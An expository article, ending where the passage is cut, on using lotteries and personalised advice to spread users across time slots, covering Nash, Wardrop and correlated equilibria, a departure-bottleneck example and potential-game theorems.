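# Randomised and personalised timing recommendations that avoid crowding one slot

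## How one good suggestion can crowd a slot

A timing recommendation suggests when to do something, such as set off for work, plug in an electric car or turn up at a walk-in clinic. A randomised recommendation assigns times to users by lottery. A personalised one is based on what the sender knows about each user, such as when their shift starts. Both are meant to prevent the crowding that occurs when everyone hears about the same quiet time.

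A slot is a period in which a user can travel, arrive, charge or be served, and which gets worse as more people choose it. The adviser is the app, agency or assistant that sends suggestions but cannot enforce them. A toll changes what a slot costs, a booking system holds places for those who reserved them and turns others away, and compulsory assignment removes the choice. An adviser, by contrast, changes only what users know or expect, and they then do as they like. *Dynamic Service Recommendation with Congestion-Dependent Joining* (2026), a study of platforms that steer customers among services, makes the same distinction between classical routing problems, in which the decision maker places each arriving customer, and the platform's problem, in which it controls only the recommendation.

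Much of the theory is about drivers choosing between roads. The same maths applies to two time slots as to two parallel roads, provided that the delay in each depends only on how many people choose it and that people commit before they see the crowd. It doesn't apply when one slot immediately follows the other, because any queue left from the first carries over into the second. The example below assumes that the first slot's queue clears before the second slot begins.

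### A hundred users and two slots

Suppose 100 users must each choose between two identical slots, A and B, and each user in a slot with *n* users waits 20 + 0.8*n* minutes. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses the same formula for two roads. With 50 users in each slot, everybody waits 60 minutes. With all 100 in A, everybody waits 100 minutes, though a single user who switched to B would have waited only 20.8.

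The social cost is the total or average cost over all users, here the average wait. If a share *p* of the users chooses A, it works out as

*p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)².

The average time is lowest at an even split, and the added time grows with the square of the imbalance. A 60:40 split adds 1.6 minutes to the average, while a 90:10 split adds 25.6.

Suppose the adviser notices that A was quiet yesterday and tells all 100 users. The statement is true when it goes out. If everyone acts on it, the wait at A is 100 minutes, and any single user would have saved 79 minutes by ignoring the message. If the adviser then reports today's figures tomorrow, the crowd moves to B. *r-Extreme Signalling for Congestion Control* (Mareček, Shorten and Yu, 2018) describes this cycle for two similar roads into a city centre. An authority announces travel times of 10 and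 20 minutes, drivers all compare them in the same way, and congestion then alternates between the roads.

The economist W. Brian Arthur described a simple version of this problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). He imagined 100 people deciding each week whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than 60 are there. No forecast that everybody shares can come true: "If all believe few will go, all will go." In his computer experiments, average attendance settled at 60, but the simulated customers held different sets of forecasting rules. He left open what would happen if they all shared one set.

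How badly uniform advice fails therefore depends on how similarly people respond to it. Suppose only 20 of the 100 users follow the tip and the other 80 divide evenly. Slot A then holds 60 users and slot B holds 40, so those who followed the tip wait 68 minutes while the people in B wait 52. The tip is already wrong, although the social cost has barely changed.

Ezaki and colleagues tested this dependence by sending the same daily broadcasts to groups of people and to populations of language-model agents. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed near an even split, both when the broadcast gave yesterday's travel times and when it named the emptier road and warned that others might switch to it. Average times were 62.0 and 61.8 minutes respectively, about what coin tossing would produce in a group of 20. Some participants regularly took the emptier road and others regularly avoided it, which may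 explain the even totals. Fifty agents running on one GPT model showed no such variety. When the broadcast named the emptier road and gave the warning, about 96 per cent of them took one road, and the average time was 95 minutes. Few switched, although at a 47:3 split an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by moving alone.

The same model, however, stayed close to balance, at 64 minutes, when the tip came without the warning, so sending everyone the same message does not always produce a crowd. The participants were paid volunteers playing a two-road game online, so their good results are weak evidence about commuters using a real app. Those results still count against treating the 100:0 outcome as a forecast. That outcome is the worst case, and results move closer to it when recipients are similar.

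### What a stable split looks like

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no user gains by changing only their own. An even split is an equilibrium because a user who moves from A to B brings B to 51 people and waits 60.8 minutes instead of 60. A 51:49 split is not, because someone in the fuller slot could cut their wait from 60.8 minutes to 60 by moving. The agents' 47:3 split was far from equilibrium, even though it held steady.

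Everyone tossing a fair coin is also an equilibrium. A user who expects the other 99 to do so expects to find 49.5 of them in either slot, so the expected wait is 60.4 minutes in both and the user gains nothing by overruling the coin. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, point out that a game with two identical options has many other equilibria, in which some users always take one option, some always take the other, and the rest randomise so that both options are equally good in expectation. In the 100-user example, 30 people could always choose A, 20 could always choose B, and the remaining 50 could each choose A with a probability of about 0.4.

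A Wardrop equilibrium is the same idea for a crowd so large that no single user affects the load: no slot in use is worse for users than another available slot. A 50:50 split meets this condition because both slots come to 60 minutes. The two concepts differ by the extra wait that one user adds by switching to a slot. That wait is 0.8 minutes with 100 users, but about half a second with 10,000 if waits depend on each slot's share of users in the same way. Cominetti and colleagues proved that as users become more numerous and individually smaller, the loads in every Nash equilibrium converge to a Wardrop equilibrium. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) cautions that convergence may take a very large number of users, so the large-crowd model may be unreliable for a clinic with 30 patients, for example.

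In this example, the even split is both an equilibrium and the outcome with the lowest social cost because the slots are identical. Mareček and colleagues give a pair of options with different cost curves, for which the social cost is lowest when about 43 per cent of users take the first, so a fair coin sends too many people there.

Even if a 50:50 split is stable and best, the crowd still needs an adviser, because the equilibrium fixes how many users take each slot but not which ones. There are about 10²⁹ ways to pick 50 users out of 100 for slot A. Each is a Nash equilibrium, and the game gives no basis for choosing among them, so users in identical situations have to make different choices without knowing who should take which slot.

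### Coins, draws and preferences

Two tests apply to any remedy. Does the load spread? And would each person, on seeing their own suggestion, still follow it? The usual name for the second condition is the obedience constraint. Telling everyone "A" fails both. (Some real users will be non-adopters, who choose without the adviser's suggestions; here all 100 receive them.)

The simplest remedy is for each user to choose a slot by tossing a coin. The number in A then averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The split is exactly 50:50 on about 8 per cent of days, and one slot has 60 people or more on about 6 per cent. Because the average wait rises with the square of the imbalance, this scatter adds only 0.4 minutes, bringing it to 60.4. For *N* users on the same schedule, the added wait is 40/*N* minutes, which is negligible in a large crowd. The coin toss narrowly passes the second test,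 because a user neither gains nor loses by obeying it.

Coin flips work because they are independent. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains that agents who randomise separately with the same probability overload a resource at a predictable rate, while agents who apply similar reasoning to the same history move together and produce much larger swings. *Shedding light on El Farol*, a mathematical treatment of Arthur's bar, shows that adaptive agents can in some cases coordinate worse than agents choosing at random.

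Electric-car charging already uses independent random delays. The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require charge points to have default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Because these defaults can cause a surge at 10 p.m., the regulations also require a random delay of up to 600 seconds before charging starts, which the owner can cancel. According to *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, the delay is meant to protect the grid when many charge points are in use at once. If 100 cars were due to start at 10 p.m. and each delay were equally likely to take any length up to the limit, about 10 would start in each minute, with a standard deviation of 3. The delay makes the rise in demand more gradual but does little to spread demand over the night, because cars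 that charge for hours still overlap almost entirely.

An adviser who can reach everyone can instead use a lottery over times that fixes the total for each slot. The adviser shuffles the 100 names and sends the first 50 to A and the rest to B. Each user still has a one-half chance of hearing "A", as with the coin, but the draws are now linked, so the split is 50:50 every time. The average wait falls from 60.4 minutes to 60. The lottery also does a little better on the second test, because a user who goes against the suggestion brings the other slot to 51 users and waits 0.8 minutes longer.

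When waits lengthen gradually, coordination saves 24 seconds. It matters more when each slot has a fixed limit. If each slot had exactly 50 places, coin tossing would leave about four users a day without one, while the exact draw would give everyone a place.

This advantage depends on knowing who will turn up. Suppose the adviser serves 1,000 people, each with a one-in-ten chance of needing a slot on a given day. If it randomly assigns exactly 500 of them to each of two slots, the load on each slot still varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 6.7. Assigning each person by an independent coin flip would give 6.9, so nearly all the benefit of coordination is lost. Cominetti and colleagues show that when many potential users each appear only occasionally, loads stay random however large the pool becomes. They found that traffic counts on a Dublin road segment, taken over three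 ten-minute intervals on Thursday mornings for two years, fluctuated much as their model predicts.

Neither the coin nor the draw accounts for users' preferences. Suppose half the users prefer A and half prefer B, and being sent to the less convenient slot feels like 10 extra minutes of waiting. The adviser's third option is to send each user to the slot they prefer. The last column of the table assumes that all other users follow the scheme.

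| Scheme | Average wait (min) | Wait plus inconvenience (min) | Gain from switching, for a user in the slot they like less (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears "A" | 100 | 105 | 89.2 |
| Each user tosses a coin | 60.4 | 65.4 | 10 |
| Exact draw of 50 names each | 60 | 65 | 9.2 |
| Slots matched to preferences | 60 | 60 | No user is in this position |

When people prefer one slot to the other, the exact draw fails the second test. On average, half its recipients are told a time they dislike, and each of them would do better by going to the other slot. Matching recommendations to preferences keeps the even split and gives everyone a reason to comply, but the adviser must learn what people prefer, and they may not answer honestly. Ikegami, Okumura and Yoshikawa (2020), in *A Simple, Fast, and Safe Mediator for Congestion Management*, designed an adviser that collects preferences and recommends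 one of two resources. They proved that reporting truthfully and following the recommendation is approximately an equilibrium in a simple setting.

Personalisation alone does not spread load, though, so the adviser also has to track how many people receive each suggestion. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, studied advice to New York pupils applying to high schools, where seats are scarce rather than time slots. In their simulations, each pupil received a personal list of good nearby programmes at which they had at least a 99 per cent chance of an offer. As more pupils acted on the lists, acceptance rates at those programmes dropped steeply, and pupils with the fewest alternatives nearby suffered most. Capping the number of pupils told about each programme kept simulated acceptance at or above the 80 per cent target.

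The researchers then ran a randomised trial with capped lists. Of the 444 pupils who received them, 16.4 per cent applied to a recommended programme, while 10.5 per cent of a control group applied to one they would have been recommended. No recipient was rejected from a recommended programme. The take-up is encouraging, but about 73 applicants put little strain on a city's schools, so the case for the cap still rests on the simulations.

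Counting and matching can also conflict. Suppose 70 of the 100 users prefer A. An exact 50:50 split sends 20 of them to B, where each faces a 60-minute wait plus 10 minutes of inconvenience. Any one of them could cut that 70-minute total to 60.8 by going to A instead, so they have reason to ignore the suggestion. The adviser can fix this by suggesting A to more users. With 56 users in A and 44 in B, the waits are 64.8 and 55.2 minutes. A user who prefers A but is told to use B then faces 65.2 minutes in all and would face 65.6 by switching, so they stay. The average total, including inconvenience, is about 62 minutes under either split, but users would follow only the uneven one.

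## Correlated equilibrium: private times that each user has reason to follow

Users had reason to follow the exact draw between two identical slots because every even split was already a Nash equilibrium. A lottery can also get users to follow schedules that are not Nash equilibria, provided that each user sees only their own time, and such a lottery is called a correlated equilibrium.

### The definition

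The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974) and restated it in terms of suggestions in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). To recommend time slots, an adviser sets up a lottery over lists that each give every user a slot, and users know the odds. The adviser draws one list and tells each user only their own slot. Users then choose freely. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no user can improve their expected outcome by ignoring the suggestion while everyone else follows theirs.

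Written out, the obedience constraint for a user *i* who hears "*s*" is

Σₓ *p*(*s*, *x*) · *c*ᵢ(*s*, *x*) ≤ Σₓ *p*(*s*, *x*) · *c*ᵢ(*t*, *x*).

Here *s* is the slot that the adviser suggests to *i*, and *t* is any other slot that *i* could choose. The letter *x* stands for one possible set of suggestions to everybody else, and Σₓ means adding up over all such sets. The probability that *i* hears *s* while the others hear *x* is *p*(*s*, *x*). The cost to *i* of using *s* when the others do *x* is *c*ᵢ(*s*, *x*), and *c*ᵢ(*t*, *x*) is the cost of using *t* instead. The constraint must hold for every user, every suggestion that user might receive and every alternative. (Aumann worked with payoffs rather than costs, so his inequality runs the other way.)

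The same probabilities appear on both sides of the inequality because a user who switches slots doesn't change what the others heard. Dividing both sides by the total probability of hearing *s* turns those probabilities into *i*'s beliefs about what the others heard, given that *i* heard *s*. The inequality then compares *i*'s expected cost of following the suggestion with the expected cost of switching. The suggestion is therefore also evidence about which slots the others will use.

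In one of Aumann's examples, two people each either hold back or push ahead, and here higher scores are better. If both hold back, they score 6 each. If only one pushes ahead, that person scores 7 and the other 2. If both push ahead, they score 0. When the two randomise separately, they average about 4.67 each in equilibrium. When a public coin toss decides who pushes ahead, they average 4.5 each.

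Aumann's lottery gives a one-third chance to each of the three outcomes in which the two people don't both push ahead. Someone told to "hold back" thinks it equally likely that the other person was told to "hold back" or "push ahead". Complying is then worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and pushing ahead is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Someone told to "push ahead" can infer that the other person was told to hold back, so complying is worth 7 and holding back is worth 6. Both people therefore have reason to comply, and each averages 5. No Nash equilibrium or public draw between Nash equilibria can give both of them that much. The lottery works because the person told to hold back can't tell which of two outcomes the adviser has drawn.

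A mixed Nash equilibrium, in which users randomise separately, is the special case where a user's own suggestion gives no information about anyone else's. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore also a correlated equilibrium, but many correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Aumann also points out that correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The constraints are linear in the probabilities, so an adviser can find the lottery with the lowest social cost by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. In some games, though, the best lottery is no better than a Nash equilibrium.

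Aumann's 1974 version allowed people to learn more than their own suggestion. He later showed that telling people only their own suggestion produces the same set of possible outcomes. In *‘‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’’*, a review of the original paper fifty years on, Forges and Ray (2024) call this the canonical representation of correlated equilibrium. An adviser therefore loses nothing by sending each user only a time. Extra detail can do harm, because complying must then be worthwhile for each piece of news a user might receive, not just on average across them.

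The 1987 definition also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. Aumann showed that if people share a prior and always choose what is best given their information, their behaviour forms a correlated equilibrium even without an adviser. If their priors differ, the theory predicts very little. In one of his examples, each player's gain is the other's loss, yet both can expect to gain 3 because they disagree about the odds. An adviser who relies on a lottery therefore needs users to know and believe its odds.

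### A road that lets one traveller through at a time

Rivera, Scarsini and Tomala apply the idea directly to departure times in *Strategic Departure Decisions and Correlation in Dynamic Congestion Games*. In their game, *n* travellers share a road that lets one person through per period, and all want to arrive by the same deadline. Leaving *k* periods before the deadline carries a penalty of *k*, because everyone would rather leave later. Arriving late adds a penalty of *C*. Travellers who leave earlier go through first, and those who leave together go through in random order.

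Any queue left at the end of one period carries into the next, unlike in the two-slot example, so the game covers adjacent slots. *Efficiency of Correlation in a Bottleneck Game* (2018), by the same researchers, describes commuters who face a similar choice among trains of fixed capacity and must reach the office on time.

A schedule lists how many periods early each person leaves. For four travellers the ideal is (4,3,2,1). Everyone goes straight through and arrives on time, and the social cost is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. No punctual schedule has a lower social cost, because four people need all four periods to get through. Letting someone arrive late so that nobody has to leave four periods early would raise the social cost whenever *C* is above 4.

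The ideal schedule is still not an equilibrium. If the first traveller leaves three periods early instead of four, two people set off together. One goes through at once and the other a period later, which delays the third traveller by a period and makes the fourth miss the deadline. The first traveller still arrives on time and has saved one period. The change harms only somebody who left later, so the first traveller has no selfish reason to avoid it.

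Rivera and colleagues found that, with at least three travellers, no fixed schedule is an equilibrium when *C* exceeds *n*. (With only two, the ideal schedule is an equilibrium.) To see why, suppose that a schedule puts someone at risk of being late, and take the earliest group to leave that contains such a person.

- If everyone in that group is certain to be late, each pays more than *n*. Any of them would do better to leave *n* periods early, which is always safe.
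- If some of the group will get through in time, any member can guarantee punctuality by leaving one period sooner. That costs 1, and the risk it removes costs at least *C*/*n*, which is more than 1.

Now suppose that nobody is at risk. Leaving more than *n* periods early is pointless, so the *n* travellers must use all *n* periods, and someone leaves *n* periods early. That person can safely leave a period later unless all the others leave together at *n* − 1. If they do, as in (4,3,3,3) for four travellers, any one of them could wait until one period before the deadline and still be on time. So under every fixed schedule, somebody gains by changing their departure time.

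The problem arises partly because there are few users. In a related model, Kawasaki, Konishi and Yukawa (2018, *Equilibria in Bottleneck Games*) find that equilibria without randomising often don't exist for a finite number of commuters, even identical ones, but do exist when the crowd is so large that each commuter's effect is negligible.

Without an adviser, the travellers have to randomise. In the worst Nash equilibrium for four travellers and a penalty of *C* = 20, each leaves three periods early with a probability of about 0.58 and four periods early otherwise. Someone is late on about 12 per cent of days, and each person's expected cost is 4, for a total of 16. In the best Nash equilibrium, one person always leaves four periods early, at a cost of 4, while the other three randomise between three and two periods early, at an expected cost of 3 each, for a total of 13.

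For *n* travellers and a large enough penalty, the total cost is *n*(*n* + 1)/2 in the ideal case, *n* + (*n* − 1)² in the best Nash equilibrium and *n*² in the worst. With 30 travellers these are 465, 871 and 900, so the total cost of even the best equilibrium is nearly double the ideal. None of the three depends on *C*. A harsher penalty makes people leave early more often, and in equilibrium the cost of this extra caution cancels out what they gain from being late less often.

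### The lottery for four travellers

Rivera and colleagues' adviser does much better. With four travellers and *C* = 20, it draws one of three patterns and then assigns the four people to the places at random:

| Pattern | Probability | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| (4,3,2,1) | 0.59 | 10 |
| (4,3,2,2) | 0.21 | 11 |
| (4,3,3,3) | 0.20 | 13 |

Nobody is late in any of the patterns if everyone complies. The expected social cost is 0.59 × 10 + 0.21 × 11 + 0.20 × 13 = 10.81. That is 8 per cent above the ideal, compared with 30 per cent for the best Nash equilibrium.

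The first check is whether a traveller who hears "4" has reason to obey. Every pattern contains exactly one 4, so the traveller learns nothing about which pattern the adviser drew. Obeying costs 4. Leaving at 3 instead is safe in the first two patterns, but in the third it puts all four people on the road together when only three can get through in time, so the traveller is late with probability ¼. The expected cost of leaving at 3 is 3 + 0.20 × ¼ × 20 = 4, so the traveller gains nothing by waiting.

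A traveller who hears "3" learns something, because the bunched pattern (4,3,3,3) has three such places and the others have one each. With random assignment, the chance of hearing "3" is 0.59 × ¼ + 0.21 × ¼ + 0.20 × ¾ = 0.35. The traveller's belief in the bunched pattern therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. Their belief in the ideal pattern falls to about 0.42, and in (4,3,2,2) to 0.15.

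Leaving at 2 is risky only in (4,3,2,2), where it would make three people compete for the last two periods. The traveller would then be late one time in three, so the expected cost is 2 + 0.15 × ⅓ × 20 = 3, the same as for complying.

A traveller who hears "2" can rule out the bunched pattern and assigns a probability of 0.58 to the ideal one. Under the ideal pattern, leaving at 1 instead means competing with the last traveller for a single period, with an even chance of being late. Under (4,3,2,2), the last period is free. The expected cost of leaving at 1 is therefore 1 + 0.58 × ½ × 20, or about 6.8, compared with 2 for complying. A traveller who hears "1" knows the whole schedule and would certainly be late if they waited any longer.

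| Suggestion | Chance of hearing it | Cost of complying | Expected cost of leaving one period later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 20 |

Longer delays don't help either. Someone who hears "4" and leaves at 2, for example, faces an expected cost of 7.4.

### Why the adviser sometimes bunches people together

The bunched pattern makes two people leave earlier than the ideal schedule requires, but it deters the first traveller from leaving later. If the adviser always drew (4,3,2,1), the person who heard "4" could leave a period later at no risk. A one-in-five chance that everyone else is leaving at 3 is just enough to stop that person from delaying.

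Bunching also creates a temptation to leave later. On a day when the pattern is (4,3,3,3), any of the three people leaving at 3 could wait until one period before the deadline and arrive on time at a cost of 1. They comply because they don't know which pattern is in use. Given what they know, an ideal day is almost as likely, and it might be a (4,3,2,2) day, when leaving at 2 could make them late. The adviser includes that pattern so that people who hear "3" will follow their advice. No further patterns are needed, because the ideal pattern is enough to deter anyone who hears "2" from deviating.

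Random assignment is essential to this. If the adviser always gave the first place on the list to Ann, the second to Ben, the third to Cara and the fourth to Dan, Cara would hear "3" only on bunched days. She would then know that the last period was free and leave in that period instead. Shuffling the names hides this from her. It also gives everyone the same expected cost of about 2.7, although on any given day one person's cost is 4 and, more often than not, another's is 1.

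The scheme would also fail if the adviser published the day's list. None of the three patterns is an equilibrium by itself, so whichever one the adviser announced, somebody would have a reason to change. Users need to know the odds of the lottery, but the adviser can't show them its result before they leave.

### A larger penalty makes the ideal more frequent

A traveller who hears "4" can save 1 by waiting a period, but in the bunched pattern waiting carries a one-quarter chance of losing *C*. To deter this, the adviser must draw the bunched pattern with a probability of at least 4/*C*. If being late is worse, *C* is larger and the adviser can draw that pattern less often.

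For four travellers, Rivera and colleagues' general solution gives (4,3,3,3) a probability of 4/*C* and (4,3,2,2) a probability of 3/*C* + 24/*C*². The first pattern adds 3 to the ideal cost of 10 and the second adds 1, so the expected social cost is 10 + 15/*C* + 24/*C*².

| Penalty *C* | Chance of the ideal schedule | Social cost with the lottery | Best Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.59 | 10.81 | 13 |
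| 40 | 0.81 | 10.39 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10.15 | 13 |

As *C* grows, the lottery's cost approaches 10, while the cost of the best Nash equilibrium stays at 13. Travellers who randomise separately will sometimes leave at the same time, and a heavier penalty makes each of those clashes worse. Under the lottery, the penalty only has to deter people from ignoring their recommended times, and those who comply never incur it.

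Rivera and colleagues suggest using this result to design a toll. Charging anyone who exits the road after the deadline has the same effect as raising *C*, and a large enough charge would bring the chance of the ideal schedule as close to 1 as the operator wanted. Nobody would pay it if everyone followed the suggestions. An adviser who cannot charge people must rely on an existing penalty, such as a missed flight or a locked exam room.

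### Accepting the lottery before seeing the suggestion

A weaker concept, coarse correlated equilibrium, asks less of the lottery and more of the users. Each user decides whether to accept the adviser's lottery before learning what it has drawn for them, and those who accept must then do as it says. Forges and Ray trace the idea to work by Moulin and Vial in 1978. The condition for a user *i* is

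Σ *p*(*s*, *x*) · *c*ᵢ(*s*, *x*) ≤ Σ *p*(*s*, *x*) · *c*ᵢ(*t*, *x*) for every slot *t*,

where both sums now run over *i*'s own suggestions *s* as well as everyone else's. The left side is the average cost of accepting, and the right side is the cost of always using slot *t* while the others follow the lottery. The obedience constraint has to hold separately for each suggestion, whereas here an attractive suggestion can make up for an unattractive one.

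With *C* still at 20, commitment lowers the social cost of the departure game from 10.81 to 10.17. The adviser draws (4,3,2,1) with probability 0.83 and (4,3,2,2) with probability 0.17, and again assigns the times at random. If one traveller refuses while the other three keep the times drawn for them, that traveller's best option is to leave two periods early every day, at an expected cost of 2.57. Accepting has an expected cost of 2.54, so everyone has reason to accept.

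The same lottery fails if people can change their minds after hearing their times. Whoever hears "4" knows that the other three are never all leaving at 3, and so can wait a period without risk. The difference between 10.17 and 10.81 comes from the adviser's inability to hold people to their word. Even with commitment, the adviser can't achieve the full ideal. If the adviser drew (4,3,2,1) every day, the average cost of accepting would be 2.5, but someone who refused and always left two periods early would never be late and would have a cost of only 2.

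Forges and Ray note that correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium coincide when every user has only two options, so commitment would add nothing in the two-slot example. With more options, the coarse version suits a booking system or a car charger that the owner has locked to a schedule, but not an app whose users see a time and then decide what to do.

### Conditions for the result

This lottery needs a hard deadline, with a large penalty for being late. If the penalty is small, with three travellers and *C* at most 1, they all leave at the deadline and accept being late. If the penalty is large, Rivera and colleagues find that it makes little difference whether people pay once for being late or again for each further period. A commuter whose boss barely notices ten minutes' lateness faces a small penalty, and so has no reason to leave early under this lottery.

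*C* must be larger for larger groups, because the best lottery then needs more bunched patterns, in which the last two, the last three and so on up to the last *n* − 1 travellers all leave together. Under Rivera and colleagues' formula, 30 travellers would get the ideal schedule on nine days out of ten only if *C* were above 4,600. If a period is a minute, being late would have to be as bad as leaving more than three days early. The near-ideal result therefore holds only for small groups or extreme penalties, and it doesn't show that an app could bring a city's rush hour close to the ideal.

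The adviser must also know the penalty fairly accurately. In the lottery for four travellers, people who hear "4" or "3" are exactly indifferent between complying and waiting a period. If their true penalty were 19 instead of 20, the first traveller's expected cost of leaving at 3 would be 3.95, and they would stop complying. The adviser can allow for this by designing the lottery as if *C* were 16, which means bunching people more often. The social cost then rises to 11.03, still far below 13. Travellers whose penalty is really 20 then lose a quarter of a period, on average, if they wait when they hear "4" or "3".

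The calculation also assumes that the adviser knows how many people will travel and that all of them take part. Suppose a fifth person travels without a suggestion on a day when the adviser has drawn (4,3,2,1). If that person leaves two to four periods early, the user who heard "1" is certain to be late, and their total penalty rises from 1 to 21. Users who expect such an outsider would have good reason to leave earlier than the adviser suggests.

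## When random advice cannot improve on ordinary choice

The departure lottery worked for a small group of travellers who shared a queue and a deadline. But when a large crowd chooses between separate slots and everyone knows each slot's cost at every level of crowding, a lottery usually can't reduce the social cost at all, even where compulsory assignment would reduce it substantially.

### A peak slot that everybody prefers

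Suppose each user of a peak slot faces an inconvenience of *x*, the share of the crowd in that slot. An off-peak slot is never crowded, but its timing always causes each user an inconvenience of 1. Traffic theorists use the same numbers for two roads. As in the earlier two-slot example, no queue carries over between the slots.

Unless the whole crowd is in the peak slot, that slot costs less than 1, so anyone in the off-peak slot would gain by moving. The only Wardrop equilibrium therefore puts everybody in the peak, at a cost of 1 each. The social cost is

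*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = 0.75 + (*x* − ½)²,

so an even split would bring it down to 0.75.

An adviser can't get the even split just by recommending it. A user told to go off-peak has a cost of 1 if they comply and 0.5 if they go at the peak instead. Assigning slots by lottery or varying the split from day to day doesn't help, because whenever anyone is told to go off-peak, the peak isn't full and its cost is below 1. Taking turns would give each user an average cost of 0.75, but users would still do better by going at the peak on their off-peak days. A toll of 0.5 on the peak would work, because both slots would then cost 1 at an even split.

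This example is extreme because the peak is never the worse choice. Suppose instead that the off-peak slot has a cost of 0.6. Without advice, 60 per cent of users choose the peak and everyone's cost is 0.6, while the lowest possible social cost is 0.51, with 30 per cent in the peak. The adviser can now at least try to keep users uncertain about which slot is better. For example, it could send 40 per cent of users to the peak on half of all days and 80 per cent on the other half, without revealing which kind of day it is.

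Users would do better to ignore the advice, whether they hear "peak" or "off-peak". More people hear "peak" on busy days, so hearing it suggests a busy day. A user who hears "peak" should put the chance of a busy day at two-thirds and expect a peak cost of 0.67, which is worse than 0.6. A user who hears "off-peak" should put that chance at one-quarter and expect a peak cost of 0.5, which is better than 0.6.

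Any other variation in the load has the same flaw. Users told "peak" must expect a load at least as high as the average, and users told "off-peak" must expect one no higher than the average. But users will follow the advice only if those told "peak" expect a load of at most 60 per cent and those told "off-peak" expect one of at least 60 per cent. These conditions can all hold only if the load is 60 per cent every day, which is what users would have chosen without advice.

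### What the potential measures

The general version of this argument uses a potential, a single number for all users that changes by exactly as much as a user's own cost when that user switches slots. If the switch saves the user 3 minutes, the potential falls by 3. Users who switch to reduce their own costs therefore also lower the potential.

For separate slots, the potential comes from filling each slot one person at a time and adding up what each arrival pays on joining. For a large crowd the sum becomes an integral,

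Φ = Σₛ ∫₀^{*x*ₛ} *c*ₛ(*u*) d*u*,

where *x*ₛ is the load in slot *s* and *c*ₛ(*u*) is the cost of that slot at load *u*. In the original example, with the off-peak cost at 1, Φ = *x*²/2 + (1 − *x*).

| Share in the peak | Potential | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The potential falls until everyone is in the peak, but the social cost starts rising once half the users are there. They differ because the potential excludes the extra delay that each arrival causes to people already in the slot, which selfish users also ignore.

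A potential is convex if its graph is bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom, so it has no separate dips where a crowd could get stuck. The potential above is convex whenever no slot gets better for its users as it fills, which is true of most kinds of waiting.

### Two theorems

Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, proved the earlier of the two main results. He worked with payoffs, so his potential is concave (an upturned bowl) and players push it up. His theorem covers games with bounded payoffs, a smooth concave potential and convex strategy sets, meaning that players can choose any blend of two available actions. Every correlated equilibrium of such a game is a lottery over choices that maximise the potential. If the potential is also strictly concave (the bowl has no flat part) and the strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded), the game has only one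 correlated equilibrium.

A commuter can't travel 30 per cent at eight and 70 per cent at ten, so the theorem doesn't cover individual travellers. It does apply to an operator who can divide a fleet between slots. Suppose two firms each own half of a large number of vans and must charge them in the peak or off-peak slot from the first example. If each firm minimises its own total cost, each sends two-thirds of its vans to the peak, and the average cost is 7/9, or about 0.78. The average would be 1 if every van had a separate owner; it is lower here because each firm takes account of the delays its vans cause one another. By Neyman's theorem, this split is also the only correlated equilibrium, so no lottery can bring the average cost closer to the minimum of 0.75.

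*Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2023) gives the result for crowds, where each user picks a single slot but is too small to affect its load. If users know the conditions and the game has a convex potential, every correlated equilibrium is a lottery over Wardrop equilibria, all of which have the same costs. The adviser can still choose among these equilibria if there are several, but the choice doesn't change anyone's costs.

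The proof compares obedience with a simple alternative. Let *y* be the loads that the adviser has drawn for today, and let *z* be the loads at the bottom of the bowl. A bowl never dips below a straight line that touches it, and the slopes of this particular bowl are the slot costs. It follows that

Σₛ *z*ₛ *c*ₛ(*y*) − Σₛ *y*ₛ *c*ₛ(*y*) ≤ Φ(*z*) − Φ(*y*).

The first sum is the expected cost to one person who ignores the adviser and picks a slot at random, in the proportions *z*, while everyone else obeys. The second is the average cost of obeying. The right-hand side is negative whenever the day's loads do not minimise the potential. So if the lottery ever draws such loads, ignoring the adviser has a lower expected cost than obeying, and so does choosing at least one fixed slot. Some suggestion must then be worth disobeying, so the lottery is not a correlated equilibrium. A lottery can therefore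 be a correlated equilibrium only if it always draws loads that minimise the potential, which are the Wardrop equilibria.

In the peak example, everyone goes at the peak under *z*. Under an even split, a user who follows the advice has an average loss of 0.75, while one who always goes at the peak has a loss of 0.5.

Because the proof uses only the average cost of obeying, it also covers coarse correlated equilibria, in which players commit to following their advice before they see it. Committing in advance lowered the cost of the departure game, but it doesn't lower the cost in this setting. It may still help when there are few players. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) identifies some two-player games with a concave potential in which commitment improves on Nash equilibrium and ordinary correlated equilibrium can't.

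Random advice still doesn't help when users have different tastes. If the early slot is an extra 10 minutes' inconvenience for some users, that adds a linear term to the potential, which stays convex. An adviser with a different aim, such as lowering peak load on a power grid, still can't do better than the best Wardrop equilibrium. Koessler and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Díaz and colleagues with the result for total cost on parallel routes, the road layout most like a set of separate time slots.

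### El Farol and the choice among equilibria

The theorems compare a lottery with an equilibrium that users have already reached. Real users may never reach one, and an adviser can then help by picking one for them.

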